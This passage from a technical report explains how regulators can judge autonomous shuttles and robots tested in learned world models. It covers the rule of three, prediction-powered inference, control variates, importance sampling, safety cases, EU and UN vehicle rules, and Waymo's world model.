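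Training searches through far more than 20 policies. It keeps adjusting the policy as long as predicted performance rises, so it can go past the policy that performs best in reality. It can then continue while real performance falls, as long as the model's overestimate grows faster than real performance drops.

A short calculation shows how a vehicle can learn to drive too fast on wet roads. A vehicle on a level curve skids when its sideways acceleration, v²/R, exceeds μg. Suppose the curve's radius, R, is 50 m and the wet road's friction coefficient, μ, is 0.4, but the model behaves as if it were 0.5. Training rewards short journeys and penalises skids, so the policy settles just below the model's skid limit, at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

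| | Sideways acceleration | Limit before skidding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 4.5 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | The vehicle holds the road |
| On the real road | 4.5 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | The vehicle skids |

If the agency tests this policy in the same model, it will pass on this curve in every drive. A thousand more drives would make the success rate look more certain but no more accurate. The model could also rank a safer policy below this one. A cautious policy that takes the curve at 45 km/h is safe on the real road, but in the model its only effect is a longer journey, so it scores lower.

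A second world model trained on the same recordings may share the error, so the agency needs a measurement of the real friction, a simulator built from independent data, or a wet test track. The Mill Street claim already excludes shuttle policies trained in the model under test.

An assessor can check whether policies exploit a world model's errors by comparing the model's accuracy for two groups of policies. Suppose the model overstates success by 5 points for policies that developers trained elsewhere and by 30 points for policies trained inside it. The 25-point gap, which pooling the groups would hide, suggests that the second group learned to exploit the model's errors.

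Reka, an AI company, points out that training can also hide errors in the opposite way, because a policy may learn to avoid situations in which the model is wrong. The policy may then perform well although the model remains untrustworthy. For example, a shuttle that has learned to avoid a street the model handles badly may have an excellent record, but that record is no reason to trust the model when a diversion forces the shuttle down that street.

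### A benchmark with frozen policies

To remove this effect, Reka built its own benchmark, WorldModelGym, around policies that it trains and freezes before any world model is involved. Each policy first acts normally in the benchmark's reference environment and earns an average score R₁. It then acts in the same environment again, but sees only the images that the world model predicts. The environment still executes every command and awards the points, which gives a second score R₂. The result is the share of its performance that the policy keeps:

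retention = R₂ / R₁

This test is like covering a shuttle's windscreen with a screen that shows the model's predictions while the shuttle drives on a real road. If the model places a pedestrian half a metre too far to the left, the policy steers around the wrong spot and its real score falls. A policy that scores 100 with a clear view and 70 with the screen has a retention of 0.7.

No model can predict every random event, such as a pedestrian's decision to step out, so WorldModelGym gives the model the true recent images at fixed intervals and records how well it recovers. The test takes little compute because the model makes only one prediction per step. Reka estimates that a planner that searches may need around 10,000 candidate rollouts per step.

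Retention is informative only if the policy depends on its observations. A shuttle that always brakes at the same spot would keep all of its performance with any model, including one that shows a blank screen. The score also uses only the environment's own rewards, so a model can have a retention of 1 and still incorrectly indicate whether a task succeeded. Such a model could replace the camera for a while but would be unreliable for judging whether policies succeed.

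The benchmark has 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 tasks with a simulated robot arm. Its "real" environments are all games or simulators. Reka's announcement describes the method but reports no scores for any world model. Reka also supplies the policies, baselines and scoring rules. A shuttle buyer can learn more from the method than from the leaderboard. The agency could try the method at walking pace on a closed track, with foam obstacles and a safety driver who can see the real road.

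## Deciding how much real-world testing is needed

A world model that overstates success can still let the agency run somewhat fewer real trials, provided that the agency uses a few real trials to measure how wrong the model is. The number of real trials needed depends mainly on the failure rate the agency is willing to accept.

### What a series of clean trials proves

Suppose the shuttle makes n full stops for the Mill Street crossing on a test track and never stops outside the permitted limits. Let p be the unknown probability that a stop fails. If the stops are independent, the probability of n clean stops in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean series would have had only a 5% chance:

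(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 clean stops let the agency be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean stops. The Canadian statistician Hanley presented the rule to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to every practising surgeon. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The exact bound matters for short series. After ten clean trials it is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

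If the shuttle has to brake fully at the crossing once a day, a failure rate of 1% means three or four failures a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one in 27 years. At ten minutes per stop, the 300 test stops needed to support the first rate take 50 hours of track time, and the 30,000 needed for the second take 5,000 hours. The Mill Street claim covers every stop, but 300 test stops without a failure support it for only 99% of stops.

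With one failure in the series, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so an agency that tolerates one failure needs roughly 470 stops to support the same 1% bound.

### RAND's driving-miles calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If no one dies during the test, the rule of three gives

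n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Ten shuttles that each cover 100 miles a day would need about 750 years.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths, and for two harder questions. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

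| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

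The figure of 275 million miles assumes that every mile carries the same risk and is independent of the others, although driving a mile of empty motorway is very different from driving a mile past a school. It also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout the test, that nobody dies during it, and that the death rate for human drivers is a known constant, although that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock deliberately looked for the smallest possible distances, so allowing for deaths during the test or uncertainty about the human rate increases the distance needed.

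The website Driverless Future criticised RAND for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, and calculated that 291 million miles were needed. The criticism is sound, because a crash that kills two people is one failure, but it changes the answer by only 6%. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees with RAND more fundamentally. He concludes that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles to meet a target for fatal crashes, while Sweden, where human drivers already have very few, would need 1.9 billion. But by the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death are compatible with a rate of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, so a test that short can't show that a fleet matches the human rate without other assumptions or evidence.

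Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and listed simulation among the methods that should supplement road tests. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these methods.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Robot researchers often run few real trials. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in each world model. After 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Thousands of simulated runs would reduce that error but add the world model's bias.

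Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of evidence. The tester draws a large random sample of scenes, runs the policy in the model on all of them, and picks n at random for real trials as well. The remaining N have only a simulated result. Let yᵢ be 1 if the policy succeeds in real scene i and 0 if it fails, and let fᵢ be the model's result for the same scene. The estimated real success rate is

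estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum runs over the simulated scenes and the second over the pairs. The second term subtracts the model's measured average error.

Suppose the shuttle succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated drives. In 100 paired drives, the model predicts 90 successes and the real shuttle achieves 80. Subtracting this 10-point gap from the simulated 90% gives a corrected estimate of 80%, the same as from the real drives alone. The simulated drives can still make the estimate more precise because they help check whether the 100 scenes were typical. If the model had predicted 93 successes in those scenes, they would have been slightly easier than average, and the corrected estimate would have fallen to 77%.

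How much precision the agency gains depends on whether the model predicts failure in the same drives that fail in reality. The table compares two models that both predict 90 successes.

| Result of the 100 pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 79 | 70 |
| Success in the model only | 11 | 20 |
| Success in reality only | 1 | 10 |
| Failure in both | 9 | 0 |
| Total disagreements | 12 | 30 |
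| Correlation between paired results | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 3.3 points | 5.4 points |

The standard error comes from the spread of the differences between paired results:

standard error = √(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

For model A, the variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.10² = 0.11, and the variance of the simulated results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is √(0.11/100 + 0.09/10,000), or 3.3 points, compared with √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4.0 points, for the real drives alone. With model A, 100 pairs give about the same precision as 144 real drives alone. With model B, the agency would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator. In this example, the correction stops helping at about 17 disagreements.

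The agency can avoid this loss by giving the simulator less weight. The method of control variates multiplies every simulated result by a weight w:

estimate = w × (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w fᵢ)

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the variance that results from it, where ρ is the correlation between paired results:

w = N/(N + n) × Cov(f, y)/Var(f)

variance = (Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

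For model A, the best weight is 0.77, and the standard error stays at about 3.3 points. For model B, the formula gives a weight of −0.22, so a simulated success would count as evidence of failure. A correlation of −0.17 in 100 pairs could be due to chance, so a cautious tester would set the weight to zero and accept the standard error of 4.0 points.

As N grows, the variance approaches (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the real trials alone, a limit also given in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026). The simulator can therefore save at most a fraction ρ² of the real trials, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3, 34% for model A and 81% for a correlation of 0.9. Increasing the simulated drives from 10,000 to a million would barely change model A's standard error. More simulated miles from a vendor add very little unless its simulator also predicts individual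 drives well.

A world model reduces the number of real trials needed only if its predictions correlate with real outcomes across the runs of a single policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the predicted and real success rates of six policies. But a model could reproduce all six rates and still be no better than chance at predicting which of a policy's runs will fail.

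### Savings in robotics studies

The largest reduction in real-world testing comes from a study by the chipmaker Nvidia. Luo and colleagues used 138 real driving episodes at intersections, each paired with a simulated reconstruction, and 781 further simulated episodes. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as they could have with 807 real episodes and no simulation. This was a favourable case, because the simulator rebuilt recorded drives and the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. Predicting how close a car comes to others in a recorded scene is also easier than predicting a rare crash.

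The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The robot's real and simulated errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the resulting precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but they don't count the 50 pairs used for training. Counting those pairs, the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to running about 6% more tests.

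In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs at a time and up to 2,100 additional simulations.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to move a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
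| General policy, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

Dropping one starting position removed the entire benefit, even though the robot, policy and simulator stayed the same. The general policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. An agency should therefore measure the correlation under the conditions it cares about. A pilot of about 50 pairs gives a rough idea of whether the rest of the simulations are worth running.

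Both studies used conventional or reconstruction-based simulators, and Badithela and colleagues list video world models as still to be tested. *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework* (2026), which introduces the MetaFine system, applies prediction-powered inference to robot scenes reconstructed in three dimensions. Learned models may save less real-world testing because of their optimism bias, which *ProWorld* (2026) also warns about. According to the trend line in *DreamTrue*, the baseline model overestimates the success rate by about 8 points when the true rate is 10%, but by only 1 point when it is 90%. A correction measured mostly in easy scenes would therefore be too small for difficult ones.

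The tester therefore has to choose the real trials at random from the same list of scenes as the simulated ones. This is easy to get wrong because, as Luo and colleagues note, test drives tend to concentrate on interesting or dangerous situations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects the most informative trials within a budget of 100, varying the camera's viewpoint, the table's height and the object's position. A tester who combines trials selected this way with simulated runs has to weight the results, because the simple formula assumes a random sample.

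Small samples can also make confidence intervals too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found that, as they added simulations, intervals from control variates could contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level implies. Their own method guarantees the stated confidence level for any number of trials.

The danger is greatest when failures are rare. Suppose the shuttle succeeds in all 100 paired drives, in the model and in reality. The paired results always match, so the formula gives a standard error close to zero. But by the rule of three, real failures that the model misses could occur in up to 3% of drives, and more simulated drives cannot lower that limit.

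### Importance sampling for rare failures

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shuttle's drives is on wet leaves at dusk, and the shuttle fails in 10% of those drives and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the agency simulates 10,000 ordinary drives, it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

Importance sampling simulates the dangerous condition more often and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with a weight equal to the condition's frequency in service, p(x), divided by its frequency in the test, q(x):

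failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × Iᵢ

Here Iᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If half of 1,000 simulated drives take place on wet leaves at dusk, the agency can expect 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500,000 drives to reach the same precision.

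The method also works on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods of this kind to an autonomous lorry's planning system and found failures that ordinary random simulation had missed. Engineers can check each suspected failure separately, as they can with the hazards that the Veo simulator revealed, but a failure rate is much harder to check.

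With a world model, that rate is subject to the model's errors in conditions where data are scarce. If the model trained on few drives over wet leaves, it may treat the road as merely wet and predict failure in 2% of those drives instead of 10%. The estimate then falls to 1 in 50,000. Importance sampling is worse than ordinary simulation in the sense that it puts half of the runs where the model is least reliable.

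The weights can also be wrong, because they depend on an estimate of how often the condition occurs. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) derives its rare situations from a model fitted to ordinary driving, so the result depends on how well that model fits the rare cases. If wet leaves at dusk actually occur in 1 in 300 drives, the true failure rate is more than three times the estimate. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out that the chosen test conditions may also fail to cover all those that matter. A tester who concentrates on wet leaves can miss failures in low sun. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples. These guarantees cover sampling error, but not error from a simulator with the wrong friction.

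The agency can use the same idea with real trials. If it stages 300 stops on wet leaves at dusk on a track and all succeed, the failure rate in that condition is at most 1%. If the condition occurs in 1 in 1,000 drives, it causes failures in at most 1 in 100,000 drives. Supporting the same limit with ordinary driving would take 300,000 drives without a failure. This calculation needs a reliable estimate of how often the condition occurs, and each other dangerous condition needs its own trials.

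### Dependent trials, new software and early stopping

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but stops made on the same day share the same tyres, temperature and road surface. For groups of m trials whose results have a pairwise correlation of r, statisticians commonly divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 30 stops on each of ten days and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 3.9, so 300 stops provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the 1% bound rises to roughly 4%.

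In the extreme case, every stop on a bad day fails. Ten days without a failure then show only that at most 26% of days are bad, however many stops the shuttle makes each day. The agency should spread its trials over many days, vehicles and drivers of the other cars. When testing the tomato policy, Badithela and colleagues avoided counting repeated trials of the same object as independent evidence. They averaged each object's five trials into one result, so each of their 60 pairs represented a different object.

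Trials run before a software update may no longer count after it. If the vendor releases a new version every month and the agency can run 100 stops a month, no version will have a bound below 3% from its own trials. Combining results from several months assumes that no update made the shuttle worse, which is often what the trials are meant to check.

Luo and colleagues propose a safer way to reuse old results by treating logs from an earlier version like simulated runs. The new version repeats a random selection of the old drives, and the old results improve the estimate only to the extent that they predict the new ones. The agency could also state the value of earlier evidence openly as a prior, a probability distribution chosen before the trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend this for tests without failures because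 it is "better to be candid than conservative". In a simple case, the agency might credit a slightly changed program with 200 clean stops, so that 100 more would support the 1% limit. Because a vendor benefits from a generous credit, the agency should set the credit before the new trials begin.

Testers can also get the result they want by choosing when to stop testing. A shuttle that fails at 1% of stops has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 stops without a failure. If the vendor may start again after each failed series, the chance of a clean series within ten attempts rises to 39%. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that stopping trials in response to the results produces too many false positives unless the tester corrects for it.

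Stopping early can save trials and still give a valid result if testers apply the right correction. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a method that lets testers stop comparing two policies as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores and reports needing up to 50% fewer trials on real robots and 70% fewer in simulation. *AnyRank* can rank several policies and use a world model's predictions as a starting point.

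The agency needs a limit on one shuttle's failure rate, but these methods only establish which policy is better. It can fix the number of stops in advance and count every series, including abandoned ones. To allow the vendor a second attempt, it can split the 5% risk of a wrong approval evenly between the two. Each attempt then needs about 370 clean stops instead of 300 to support the 1% limit.

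## Making the deployment decision and monitoring afterwards

After these tests, the agency has figures for stopping errors, success rates and bounds on failure rates. It cannot decide from any one of them whether the shuttle may carry passengers past Mill Street. Somebody has to explain how the results together support a claim about people's safety, and how much of that claim would still hold if one result were wrong.

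### A safety case for a warehouse robot

Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to bring to market. The writer starts with the overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. A careful writer also records what would make each step false.

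Suppose a robot carries bins through warehouse aisles where people also walk. It travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.3 m + 0.75 m = 1.05 m to stop. A laser scanner triggers the brakes when somebody is within 1.2 m. A worker stepping out of a side aisle may appear much closer than that, so the robot's policy has to slow it down before blind corners. The manufacturer has tested this behaviour mainly in a world model.

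| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hazard list covers the ways the robot could injure someone | Site inspection, accident records, interviews with staff | A hazard nobody listed, such as a ladder across an aisle |
| 2 | The robot stops in time for anyone the scanner detects at 1.2 m | Measured stops with the heaviest load on the smoothest floor | Worn brakes or spilled oil |
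| 3 (fails if the world model is wrong) | When someone steps out at a blind corner, the robot hits them at most once in 10,000 times | 30,000 simulated encounters and 300 staged ones with a dummy, all without a collision | Simulated workers are more careful than real ones |
| 4 | The robot operates only where steps 2 and 3 hold | A speed limiter and a map of permitted aisles | Somebody moves the shelves |
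| 5 | The operator will notice if any of this changes | Logs, incident reports and regular brake tests | Nobody reads the logs |

Suppose the model learned from recordings in which workers heard the robot coming and waited. Its simulated workers would wait too, so a robot that barely slows down could pass all 30,000 simulated encounters. If those runs are excluded, the manufacturer has only the 300 staged encounters, which by the rule of three put the upper limit on the collision rate at 1%. If workers step out in front of the fleet 1,000 times a year, that limit means ten collisions a year, compared with one in ten years when the simulated runs are counted.

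The manufacturer can repair step 3 by adding a limiter that keeps the robot to 0.5 m/s at every mapped corner, without improving the model. At that speed the robot stops within about 18 cm, so braking measurements could support most of the step, though the robot would deliver fewer bins per hour.

The company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it can easily collect only favourable evidence. In 2006, 14 British servicemen died when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, although contractors and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed from the outset that the Nimrod was safe and missed serious dangers in its design. An assessor should therefore look for ways step 3 could be false before reading the manufacturer's reasons for believing it.

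### Assessing the model or the product

Most sector rules apply to the finished product. An authority approves a vehicle or a medical device, and the simulator matters only as a source of evidence. This approach requires no legal definition of a world model and keeps attention on the machine that can hurt people. The case for assessing the model itself is that its errors affect every system trained or tested in it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider rules for a system's outputs and permitted actions insufficient on their own.

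Both positions run into difficulty when many products use the same model. Suppose manufacturers of 20 products rely on world models for part of their testing, and each model has a 5% chance of containing a serious undiscovered error. Whether they use 20 independent models or share one, the expected number of affected products is one. But the chance that half or more of the products are affected is less than one in ten million with independent models and 5% with a shared model, because an error in the shared model affects all 20. Wang and colleagues call this kind of shared weakness common-mode failure.

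Product-level assessment can also miss the pattern after deployment. If each of the 20 operators normally has one unexplained late stop a year, an operator that has two won't notice anything unusual, because chance alone produces two or more in 26% of years. A total of 40 late stops across all 20 operators, instead of the expected 20, would be a strong warning, but only to someone who receives all the reports and knows that the products share a model.

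Certifying the model would not solve the problem either. A model that overestimates friction by 8% is adequate for the Mill Street crossing at 30 km/h but dangerous at 50 km/h. Manufacturers also adapt the models they buy, and testing the original provides little evidence about abilities added later.

It is better to approve products and keep a shared record for each model. The record would contain facts that several buyers need, such as the model's version, what its training data covers, its measured errors under stated conditions and its known faults. Each product's assessor would then test only what the record does not establish for that use. The supplier would have to notify every manufacturer using the model when anyone finds a serious fault.

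### What vehicle rules require of virtual testing

European vehicle rules already contain parts of this arrangement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive between fixed points or park themselves. A manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not pose more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services. It may use simulation, but approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness physical tests, for example with a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. The authority also chooses which combinations of speed, target and road layout to test.

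Part 4 of the regulation's third annex covers the credibility of the simulator. Its main requirements for the manufacturer are to:

- state the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits
- justify the permitted difference between simulated and real results
- identify the inputs that affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary
- store every version whose results it submits, and be able to rerun random simulations exactly
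- collect this evidence in a "simulation handbook"

The authority checks the handbook and may run its own physical tests. Its assessment sets the limits within which the manufacturer can use the simulator as evidence. A manufacturer may reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, but if it relies on another company's tools, it must explain why it trusts them. Part 4 places no such duty on the supplier, so it does not create the warning system needed for a shared model.

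The European Commission set no numerical tolerance, and some of its requirements fit learned simulators badly. Verification is supposed to give assurance that the simulator will not behave unrealistically on inputs that nobody can test. The validation scenarios should also be enough to show that it will perform the same way outside them. Without equations to support them, both claims are hard to justify for a learned model. Part 4 does not explicitly require manufacturers to keep training data separate from validation data, so an authority has to ask whether they did.

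*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. Under the original small-series scheme, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The amendment began to lift this limit for automated parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. A shuttle for a predefined area remains under the small-series scheme.

In June 2026, governments adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving at the vehicle standards forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that governments adopted identical rules in separate votes under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one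 another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation on 28 July and will consider it adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the official notice. A UNECE official told the news agency AFP that he expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

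The parallel draft requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road testing, prepare a safety case and have a system for monitoring vehicles after release, according to a summary in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on these elements and on audited safety management than on strict tests with pass marks. This leaves room for learned simulators but lets each authority decide how accurate they must be. The drafters planned to submit guidance on simulation credibility and other subjects in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

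A workshop in May considered extending the virtual-testing provisions to other vehicle rules. Most participants supported using the automated-driving text as the basis, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, but they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. Assessors of world models most need guidance on these three points.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023. A company that follows it writes a safety case and addresses a long list of possible gaps, but the standard sets no pass mark for a vehicle or its simulator.

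Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards and do not need approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The vote in June commits the United States to consider the UN rules in its own rule-making, but not to adopt them. A US agency that buys a shuttle therefore cannot assume that a federal regulator has examined the vendor's simulator, so it has to write its own requirements into the contract.

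| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Treatment of virtual tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Credibility assessment required; physical tests also required |
| UN regulation under the 1958 agreement | Adopted by the forum, expected to enter into force in January 2027 | Credibility criteria, safety case and monitoring |
| UN regulation under the 1998 agreement | Adopted by the forum; each country decides on its own rules | The same requirements, without mutual recognition |
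| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case without fixed pass marks |
| US federal law | Self-certification | No approval before sale |

### Waymo's World Model

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a world model for testing its driving software, the Waymo Driver. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to generate camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser light. Engineers can change the weather and time of day with written instructions, rearrange roads and traffic, or test a different driving action. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a vehicle driving the wrong way.

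Simulating rare events is sensible because no company can test every software release in a real tornado. Waymo also points out that simulators built only from its own recordings cannot cover events its cars have never encountered, whereas Genie 3 has learned from a very large and diverse set of videos. But Waymo has the least real data for checking simulations of these events. A video of an elephant shows what one looks like, but the model still has to generate the lidar signal and predict how the animal will react to an approaching car.

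Waymo says the resulting scenes are realistic and create a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its announcement gives no validation figures, such as the error in predicted distances or speeds, a comparison of collision rates in the model and on the road, or a measure of how accuracy changes in longer scenes. In one example, the simulation first follows a real event, then switches to generated images that show the software evading a vehicle going the wrong way. After the switch, there is no recorded outcome to check the prediction against.

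Waymo says that the model can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would detect, and that this gives the highest degree of realism and factuality. But a dashcam records no lidar data, so nobody can check the simulated lidar data against a recording. Waymo could test the method on its own cars by giving the model only the camera images from a drive and comparing the lidar data it generates with what the car recorded.

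At the time of the announcement, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. A good safety record over that distance is evidence about the whole service, including the sensors, the maps, the choice of roads and the road testing used to correct earlier mistakes, but it is weak evidence about the simulator. Waymo could run a safe service with a poor simulator if it found the software's errors on test tracks. A crash does not necessarily discredit the simulator either, because the software may have failed in a way the simulator predicted.

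The record is least informative about rare events. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 50 million miles, and the simulator predicts that the software handles it safely 95% of the time. In 200 million miles, the cars would meet it about four times. If the true success rate were 95%, they would handle all four safely 81% of the time. If it were 80%, they would still do so 41% of the time, so four successes would hardly distinguish between the two rates.

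Waymo's road miles would be much more useful if the company saved them for paired tests. It could select hard braking and near misses that were not in the model's training data, start the simulation a few seconds before each event, and compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones. If Waymo published the errors by weather, speed and type of road user, outsiders could judge where to trust the model.

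### Independent evaluation and access to the simulator

A company can hire an outside laboratory and still control the result by choosing the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues therefore want independent parties to define the test conditions as well as run the evaluation. They also want agencies that rely on a vendor's simulator to be able to examine it.

For Mill Street, the agency could begin with sealed tests. It would record stops on the track, give the vendor the opening images, speeds, friction values and brake commands, and withhold the stopping points until the vendor had delivered its predictions. The vendor would not have to reveal the model's weights. But because the vendor would know the speed and friction, it could calculate the stopping points with the braking equation instead of running the model. An observer should therefore watch the runs, repeat some of them and record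 the software version.

The agency needs direct access as well as sealed tests, because it also has to search for dangerous situations that nobody has recorded. That search may take thousands of runs, with the agency adjusting each run based on the results of the one before. The vendor could provide a remote connection or a secure room in which evaluators choose scenes and policies and keep the complete results. Evaluators should also be able to run a deliberately bad policy, such as one that brakes two seconds late. If that policy rarely has an accident in the model, there is a problem with the simulation.

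If the vendor refuses access, the agency can use a simulator from another source. It should ask whether that simulator and the vendor's share a base model or training recordings before treating agreement between them as confirmation.

### Approval, restriction and refusal

The agency can now decide what kind of deployment the evidence supports. The failure rate it can accept determines how many real trials it needs, and the table lists the other conditions.

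| Subject | Approve | Restrict | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Within the permitted limits in all claimed conditions | Within the limits only in some conditions, such as on dry roads | Outside the limits, and no lower speed or other safeguard compensates |
| Real tests | Cover the most dangerous claimed conditions | Cover a smaller set of conditions | Too few to support any useful claim |
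| Training and testing | The policy did not train in the model that tests it | It did, but track tests or an independent simulator support a narrower use | The same model did both, and there is no other evidence |
| Access | The agency chose the tests and could run the simulator | The agency could use only sealed tests | The vendor chose all the tests |
| Monitoring | Logs and reporting work before release | An attendant and frequent inspections fill a temporary gap | Nobody could reconstruct an accident |

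The least favourable row should decide the outcome, because excellent logs do not make up for a model that predicts stopping distances 5 m too short. To avoid a refusal because of the model, the vendor can remove it from the safety case and rely on real tests alone, if there are enough of them.

If the shuttle would be safer than the vehicles it replaces, refusing deployment also leads to avoidable injuries each month. The agency does not yet know whether the shuttle would be safer when it makes the decision, which is a good reason to prefer a restricted release where the possible harm is small and the release will produce the missing evidence.

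For the first months, the agency could limit the shuttle to 20 km/h and put a trained attendant on board. At that speed, the prediction stays within the permitted metre even if a friction of 0.4 is mistaken for 0.5. The agency should plan this stage around the 1% failure rate that 300 clean track stops support, rather than the lower rate the model predicts. If it expects 100 full stops, it should be prepared for one to go wrong. The attendant is an imperfect safeguard, since people lose concentration when they rarely have to intervene.

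### Logs, incident reports and early warnings

Zhang and colleagues propose a time-stamped record of what a machine perceived, the state it inferred and what it did. Suppose the shuttle overruns the line at Mill Street on a wet day. The log shows that the camera detected the pedestrian in time, the software estimated the friction coefficient at 0.5, and the shuttle began to brake 20 m before the line at 50 km/h. The wheel sensors show a deceleration of 3.9 m/s², which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.4. The camera and the brakes worked, but the friction estimate was too high.

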